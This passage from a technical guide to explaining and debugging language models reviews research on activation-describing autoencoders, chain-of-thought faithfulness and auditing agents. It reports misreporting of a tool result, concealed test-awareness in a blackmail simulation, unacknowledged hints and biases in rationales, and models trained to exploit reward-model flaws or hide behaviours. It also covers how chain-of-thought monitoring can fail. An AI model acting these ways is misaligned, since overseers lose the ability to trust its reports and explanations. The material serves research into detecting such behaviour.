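A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model in the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers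 couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

### Paraphrasing to look for hidden codes

If the verbalizer's descriptions contained information hidden in their word choice or the order of their points, rewriting them would destroy it and lower the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

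These results make a code based on style or word order unlikely. They are weaker evidence against private codes like those in Dingeto's toy models, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is faithfully paraphrased. The reconstructor might still recognize "A nurse called Anna" after it was translated into French. A separately trained reconstructor is a better test for such codes.

### Signs that the model has recognized a test

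Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a safety test, and they don't always mention it. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted a transcript if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this condition in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

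A single positive description is enough for a transcript to count, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would count (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the background rate from 50 internal coding transcripts. Two of them (4%) met the condition, and both were about designing evaluations. A rate of 26% is well above that background, but a rate of 6% isn't.

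There is no direct record of what the model represented about being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction. In all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use left the rate equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

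The Jacobian lens gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens returned "fictional" and "simulation". An activation that the NLA method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the references to tests. Both methods could still be responding to text that looks like a benchmark, even if that resemblance had no effect on the model's behaviour.

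The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how confident the model was. They can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA method detected one, partly because a random sample of 50 tokens can miss a short passage in a response thousands of tokens long.

### Confabulation and how to read a description

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description mentioned a particular set of royal annals that the text didn't name.

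They compared claims about the input text with the text itself and drew two rules from the results:

- **Trust themes more than details.** The text more often supported a claim about its subject than a name, a number or a quotation.
- **Look for claims that recur across tokens.** Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Suppose a developer generates descriptions of the activations at ten neighbouring tokens in a support bot's answer. Eight mention a refund deadline, and one gives the customer's name as Martin. The deadline is worth investigating because it recurs, and the developer can check the name against the prompt.

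Recurrence helps, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions and a consistent bias would recur too. The two rules also come from claims about the text, which researchers could check. Claims about the model's reasoning may be less reliable.

A developer can get a little more evidence about whether a claim is true by deleting it and measuring how much worse the reconstructor's output becomes. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

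Training can reduce confabulation directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, with no clear loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training instead, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. It replaced a detailed account of a Korean language event with phrases such as "likely university setting".

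### Costs and released models

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours), not counting the warm start, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and generates about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million output tokens, while describing 50 selected tokens would take about 25,000.

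Developers can avoid the training cost if someone has released an NLA for their model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced that Neuronpedia hosts two that Anthropic trained, one for Gemma-3-27B and one for Llama-3.3-70B. NLAs for two Qwen models are also available:

| Model | Layer | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 41 | Neuronpedia's website and API |
| Llama-3.3-70B-IT | 53 | Neuronpedia's website and API |
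| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20 | Released verbalizer and reconstructor |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Not listed | Neuronpedia's website |

The developer Andy Xu trained the smallest of these NLAs. Neuronpedia found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but couldn't get it to show planned rhymes. Anthropic has also released its training code, and Neuronpedia accepts NLAs from other developers.

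In May, the API allowed 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Describing a 10,000-token transcript at that rate would take more than five hours, so it makes sense to start with the tokens in and just before the faulty part of the output.

Another way to cover a long transcript is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best length for the stretch depends on the information being sought. When Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, so averaging over it helped. When a model was hiding a secret word, the word was easiest to find at the token that opened its reply, and averaging diluted it.

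The Jacobian lens takes much less compute than an NLA to run on every token, and it is often sufficient. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator readouts from either the lens or an NLA and had it assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four of the six. On a transcript involving a hidden reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the NLA. The lens had returned words such as "reward" and "rejection", which were too vague to settle what the model represented about its goal. But the comparison is biased towards NLAs because the correct answers came from earlier NLA results.

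### Finding information that the model doesn't state

NLAs can reveal information that a developer can't get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this benefit may be smaller for more capable models.

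An NLA normally covers only one layer and can miss information that is clearer in other layers. With six of the secret-keeping models, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer Bazzani and Mossing had trained it on. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once improved the results on these models.

Developers can also use NLAs to examine what fine-tuning changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, then had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. Training the NLA further on such differences with reinforcement learning improved the results on models not used in its training. These results are independent,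 but a single hidden word is probably easier to find than the many small changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

### Predicting what would change an answer

A description of what an activation contains doesn't necessarily reveal why the model gave its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

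In one experiment, AI agents read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE to examine the activations. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This held for agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and after attempts to find better prompts and settings.

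The tools' outputs influenced the predictions, but misleading outputs offset the helpful ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the NLA outputs stated that one caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agents change the prompt or the activations, because the agents would then have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. A developer with access to the model can change both. If a description suggests that the parameter names caused the error, the developer can test that directly by generating 30 responses with the old names and 30 with new ones.

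## Asking the model to explain its own answer

Most developers who want an explanation ask the model for one, since this needs only a text API. They can request a rationale after the answer, or read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

### Requested rationales and visible reasoning

When a developer asks a model to explain its answer, the model generates text that fits the question, the answer and the request. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. A model that has rejected a loan application is likely to cite "high debt relative to income" whether or not debt affected the decision. A different model that had no part in the decision could write the same explanation from the same transcript.

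A model writes its visible reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But attention heads can still draw on the prompt directly while the model writes its answer, so a factor can affect the answer without ever appearing in the reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues found an example in which Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning, it cited the show's popularity as the cause. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

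Some APIs also hide the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the Claude API never returns the raw reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. The full reasoning may include factors that the summary leaves out. Developers can't cut or alter reasoning they never receive, so some of the tests below need an open-weight model.

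### Inserting a hint

A hint test creates a case in which the developer knows one cause of the answer:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again in a new conversation, with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation credits the hint.

In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

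A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. These rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment, because a model can mention a hint without crediting it for the answer. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

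The test also needs cases in which the hint made no difference, since a model that always credited the hint would otherwise get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues included such cases in a test where users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. When Claude Opus 4.8 explained other models' verdicts, it credited the user's opinion every time, even when the verdict would have been the same without it. Qwen3-8B, explaining its own verdicts, credited the opinion in only 1% of the cases where it had mattered. Neither kind of explanation helps a developer tell whether the user's opinion changed the verdict.

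### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A truncation test shows how much of the reasoning the model needed. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a version in which researchers keep the first 75%, 50% or 25% of the reasoning, add a sentence saying that this is enough information, and let the model answer. If the answer after 25% is the same as the original, the model didn't need the rest to reach it. Comparing the answers themselves is better than comparing their accuracy. Cutting the reasoning turns some wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

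Models often reach their answer well before they stop reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often switch from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that the later steps didn't change the answer's probability. Those later steps may still justify the answer correctly, but they don't show how the model arrived at it.

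Models produce more unnecessary reasoning on easy questions than on hard ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations. On easy recall questions from MMLU, the classifiers could identify the answer long before a reader of the reasoning could. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, but only up to 30% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

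Developers can also alter a step in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes, but this test is easy to get wrong. Suppose the reasoning calculates 12 × 4 = 48, adds 5 and ends with "the answer is 53". If a developer changes 48 to 58 but leaves the last line alone, the model may just copy 53. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes this effect in a model that clearly needed its reasoning, since it answered only 1.5% of the questions correctly without any. When given a finished chain of reasoning, it still relied mainly on the answer written there. The developer should therefore cut the text right after the altered step and let the model continue from there.

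In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it to leave out an obvious item. For Einstein, the extreme version said to avoid him out of hatred for humans, while the plausible one said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

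| Model | Item listed normally | Item listed after extreme thought | Item listed after plausible thought | Extreme thought disclosed | Plausible thought disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The reasoning clearly affected the lists, but the rationales rarely mentioned the part that had this effect. The models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed the acceptable reason far more often than the hostile one, which suggests that rationales may not reveal embarrassing causes. The inserted thoughts were unlike what these models normally write, so the rates may differ for ordinary reasoning. Some chat templates delete reasoning from earlier turns, so developers who repeat the test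 should check that it is still in the context when they ask for the rationale.

A model that passes these tests probably uses its written reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the model may still use something else, and that the text may leave out something relevant.

### Asking what would flip the answer

A developer can also ask the model for the smallest change to the input that would reverse its answer, then make the change and run the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends a new context window for the second run, because the original answer could bias the result.

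Suppose a model rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 but would approve the same applicant at $52,000 or more. The model is then asked to edit the income so that the decision changes. An edit to $45,000 fails to change the decision, while an edit to $150,000 changes it but reveals little about where the limit is. Models make both mistakes, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores the size of an edit separately from whether it works. It also checks whether the edit changes the words that people consider relevant.

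An explanation can be useful without naming an exact limit if it helps people predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including medical diagnosis and income prediction. Five other models predicted each answer with and without the explanation:

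gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The measured reductions were between 11% and 37%. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain real information about a model's decisions. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

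Karvonen and colleagues found no such gain when two Qwen models explained unexpected behaviours in realistic conversations. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions based on a short list of named facts, while the conversations were long and contained many possible causes of the behaviour. A loan decision is more like the yes-or-no tasks, so a model's explanation of one is more likely to be useful.

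### Reasoning that a task requires

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) supports monitoring models through their visible reasoning, arguing that this reasoning should be harder to fake when a model needs it to solve the task. If a model has to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, those results are part of the computation and a reader can check them.

But the reasoning can be necessary and still leave out an important factor. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used diagnosis questions for which the model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model was right:

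minimum share influenced = (correct with the fact − correct without it) ÷ correct with the fact

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the model's reasoning almost never mentioned either.

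Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model might need written reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass without mentioning it in the text. They expect a factor to appear in the text when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but they haven't shown this. If a model assessing a loan application writes out its calculation of the monthly repayments, the calculation is therefore fairly good evidence of how it got that figure, but if it doesn't mention the applicant's religion, that is weak evidence that religion had no effect.

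### Training models to explain themselves

Fine-tuning can make self-explanations much more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on three kinds of explanation, using the results of other interpretability methods as the correct answers:

| What the model explains | Source of the correct answer | Trained on itself | Other model, same training | Without training |
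|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a feature fire | Existing labels for SAE features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What happens after patching an activation | The patching experiment | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What happens after removing a hint from the prompt | The model's answer without the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row gives a judge's score out of 100 for explanations of Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3-8B as the other model. The other rows give the percentage of exactly correct explanations of Qwen3-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B as the other model. In all three tasks, a model explained itself better than the other model explained it. For features, it also needed far less training data.

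Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access to a model's own internals, but it is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. In the hint task, a fine-tuned copy could also work out what the original would answer without the hint, with no record of how the original had reached its first answer. The feature descriptions were also scored against automatic labels, which have the faults described earlier.

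Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models on a much wider range of behaviours, asking them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the output. A model trained to predict itself did no better than the other model trained on the same data. They suggest the advantage may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on varied tasks. Mayne and colleagues, who didn't train their models, found a small advantage. Models' explanations of their own answers had gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer.

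The training can be useful even without privileged access. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such edits, they tested it on the disputes in which users stated an opinion. It recognized 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Before training, it had said every time that the opinion changed its verdict. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well because their claims were confident and specific but often wrong, and misled the strongest predictors.

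### Testing loan explanations before relying on them

A stated reason has one clear advantage over a chart of attention weights: it makes a prediction that a product team can test without access to the model's weights. Suppose a lender's model approves or rejects applications and gives a reason for each decision. The team can test the reasons as follows:

1. Draw 200 past decisions at random and list the factor or factors that each explanation cites.
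2. Run each application again ten times, unchanged and in new conversations, to find its normal approval rate.
3. Change only the cited factor, to a value that should reverse the decision if the explanation is right. Update any figures that depend on it, such as the ratio of debt to income, so that the application doesn't contradict itself. Run this version ten times.
4. As a control, change a factor that the explanation doesn't cite and run that version ten times.
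5. Compare the approval rates. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15.

This takes 6,000 short requests. The results for each application suggest what to do next:

| Cited factor | Control factor | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the decision | No effect | The cited factor mattered | Accept the reason, but test for omitted factors |
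| No effect | No effect | The reason is wrong, or another problem was enough for the same decision | Change all the cited factors together |
| No effect | Changes the decision | The explanation left out an important factor | Don't show the explanation to the applicant |
| Changes the decision | Changes the decision | Both factors mattered, or the case was borderline | Try smaller changes to both |

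An explanation can pass this test and still omit a factor that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, using pairs that differed in one factor. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt ratio as decisive against one applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other. Debt probably mattered in both decisions, so changing the debt would not have revealed the effect of religion.

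The team should therefore make its own list of factors that must not affect a decision, such as sex, religion and writing style, and create two versions of every application for each factor. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, looks only at the pairs with different decisions. If the model approves only version A in b pairs and only version B in c pairs, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

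If 2,500 pairs give b = 160 and c = 100, version A's approval rate is 2.4 points higher and the statistic is 13.8. A difference that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 5,000 tests. A team that tests 20 factors should require a probability below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 1 in 400, and this result meets that threshold.

The 200 applications from the first test are too few for this one, because a gap of 3.7 points would be a net difference of about seven decisions. Ordinary variation between runs could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

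## Debugging a model with several tools

Running every tool on a faulty output would take days and produce more leads than a developer could check. It is usually faster to work in this order:

1. Reproduce the fault and measure how often it occurs.
2. Vary the prompt to find out what triggers it.
3. List the possible causes, and use the cheapest tool that would give a different result for each.
4. Test the likeliest cause by changing it.
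5. Fix the fault and measure its rate again.
6. Keep the case as a regression test, and run it on every later version of the model.

### Measuring the fault and varying the prompt

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so one bad answer is weak evidence of how common a fault is. CHIVE, the pipeline Karvonen and colleagues used to study unexpected behaviours, automates the first two steps. An AI investigator writes a yes-or-no question to determine whether a response shows the fault, and keeps it the same throughout. Another model answers the question for 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to each edited prompt. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits, which costs about $1 to $2 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

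Some of the causes it found would be hard to guess from the faulty output alone. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file name was missing. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the user's message said "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

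Thirty responses are enough to detect large effects. If a fault occurs in half of them, the true rate could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower. Reliably detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 responses to each version of the prompt. Rare faults also require more responses, since a fault with a true rate of 5% has about a one in five chance of not appearing in 30 responses.

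Each edit should change only one thing. When Karvonen and colleagues checked their edits, about a tenth had changed several things at once. In a separate check, another agent made the same changes in its own way, and about a tenth of the effects disappeared. A developer should therefore repeat an important edit with different wording before relying on the result.

### Choosing a test that separates the causes

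Suppose a support bot promises refunds within 60 days, although the company's limit is 30. The developer can separate the most likely causes without looking at a single activation:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated document in the prompt | Change "60" to "45" in the document | The bot promises 45 days |
| The fine-tuning data | Run the same prompt without the fine-tuned adapter | The fault disappears |
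| The original model | Run the same prompt without the adapter | The fault remains |
| A wrong chat template | Compare the token IDs with those used in training | The tokens differ, and correcting them removes the fault |

An attention plot would be less useful at this stage because it could look the same in every case.

If the fine-tuning data is the likely cause, the developer can search it for "60 days" before calculating any influence scores. Tools that read activations are worth using when prompt edits and searches leave several explanations possible, or when the question is about something that doesn't appear in the model's output.

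After a fix, the regression test should use the same yes-or-no question as before. If none of 30 responses shows the fault, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With no faults in 300 responses, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The test should also include prompts for which the unwanted behaviour would be correct, to check that the fix hasn't suppressed it there too.

### Russian replies to English prompts

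Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one example from Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), a distressed user wrote in English, in the middle of the night, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

Russian appeared in descriptions of the model's activations before the prompt reached the word "vodka", an obvious possible cause. The description at "next" included the phrase "opens with Russian", and the one at "sitting" included a reference to broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. An SAE feature that promotes the tokens "Russia" and "Moscow" also started firing at "next". Activations can't contain information from later tokens, so "vodka" could not have caused any of this.

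The system card calls the tool that wrote these descriptions an activation oracle, but it wrote them without being given a question, as an NLA does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published the case as an example of using NLAs. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so it didn't need the word "vodka" to switch languages. The word may still have made the switch more likely, but testing this would require comparing how often the model switches with and without the word over many responses.

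They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the upcoming reply long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was adding foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very weak cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered whether it had learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. To predict such replies, a model would have to work out the original language from traces in the translation. The researchers later found training data that fit this description.

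The match is good evidence because the hypothesis was specific and came before the discovery. But neither account mentions retraining the model without those examples, so the size of their effect is unknown. A developer whose model has a similar fault could run a removal test on a small adapter, then check that the repaired model still answers in Russian when asked.

The team might have reached the same hypothesis without an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described the fault, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible explanations. The faulty translations were among the first three explanations in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, so their wording may have made it easier to guess.

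It makes sense to start by asking a model for hypotheses, since this takes very little effort. For this fault, a developer could then run a language detector over the fine-tuning data, list the English prompts with replies in other languages, and remove translation requests from the list. The NLA added evidence that the model already represented Russian before the most suspicious word in the prompt.

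### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

In automated tests, Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

The first SAE results included features related to deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had misreported the result on purpose. The model might instead have worked out 491 itself and repeated its own answer. Timing could distinguish these explanations, because if the model had planned to deceive the user, signs of deception should appear before the false report.

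The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned it.

They tested this account with an attribution graph, which traced the answer to two competing sources. An "ends in 91" feature was active on the user's message, before the model had called the tool, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier feature had a stronger effect.

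Checking the NLA's account against the graph was useful because the graph could have contradicted it, by showing no sign of 491 in the user's message or no effect of that feature on the answer. But the graph estimates effects from gradients and doesn't show why the model gave more weight to its own answer. Turning down the "ends in 91" feature would test the explanation more directly, since the model should then be more likely to report 492.

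A developer with only a text API could test it by giving the model a calculation too hard to do without a tool. The model would have no answer of its own, so it should report the tool's wrong number.

The fault matters even if the model didn't plan it. After the model wrote "491", features related to deception became active. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, its replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Users need to know when a model's answer differs from the tool's, so a regression test should use a rigged tool and require the model to report both numbers.

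### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger fault, which the company traced mainly by counting words. Its models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The investigation started with complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked to include them in the check.

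Splitting the traffic by personality setting gave the decisive clue. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

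A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many more examples, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a developer should read a sample of matches before deleting them all.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress these mentions. A word count saved as a regression test after GPT-5.1 would have made the later increases easier to catch.

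### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In each of these cases, the developers already knew what the fault was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether tools help an AI agent find the common cause of many odd behaviours. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training.

The pretraining data for this version included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

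The auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's report. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours.

Anthropic's announcement of the method gives the win rates for agents without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the other conditions:

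| Data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12% to 15% |
| Pretraining data only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| Pretraining and later training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Higher win rate |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

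The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. One likely reason is that its training text didn't include the documents about the Oxford study. In earlier research, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model.

Plain search worked well when agents had only the pretraining data, because they often searched for "reward model" and quickly found the invented study. When they could also search the later training data, they concentrated on that and often missed the study in the pretraining data. This is a reason for developers to tell agents to search the data from every stage of training.

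Some choices in the test favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general concept, and a developer facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparisons with earlier results less direct.

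At a win rate of 12%, most reports miss the cause. Ten independent runs would have about a 72% chance of including at least one success, compared with at most 26% without an NLA. The developer would still have to test each proposed cause to find out which report was right.

### When better tools don't help an agent

Testing a tool on a single target can't show how well it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

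With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It removed the chat template so that the target continued the text it was given, and it used another model to write many varied prompts. The tool made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the variety of the prompts mattered more than removing the template.

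Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly with the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. For models with stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the agent perform worse. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

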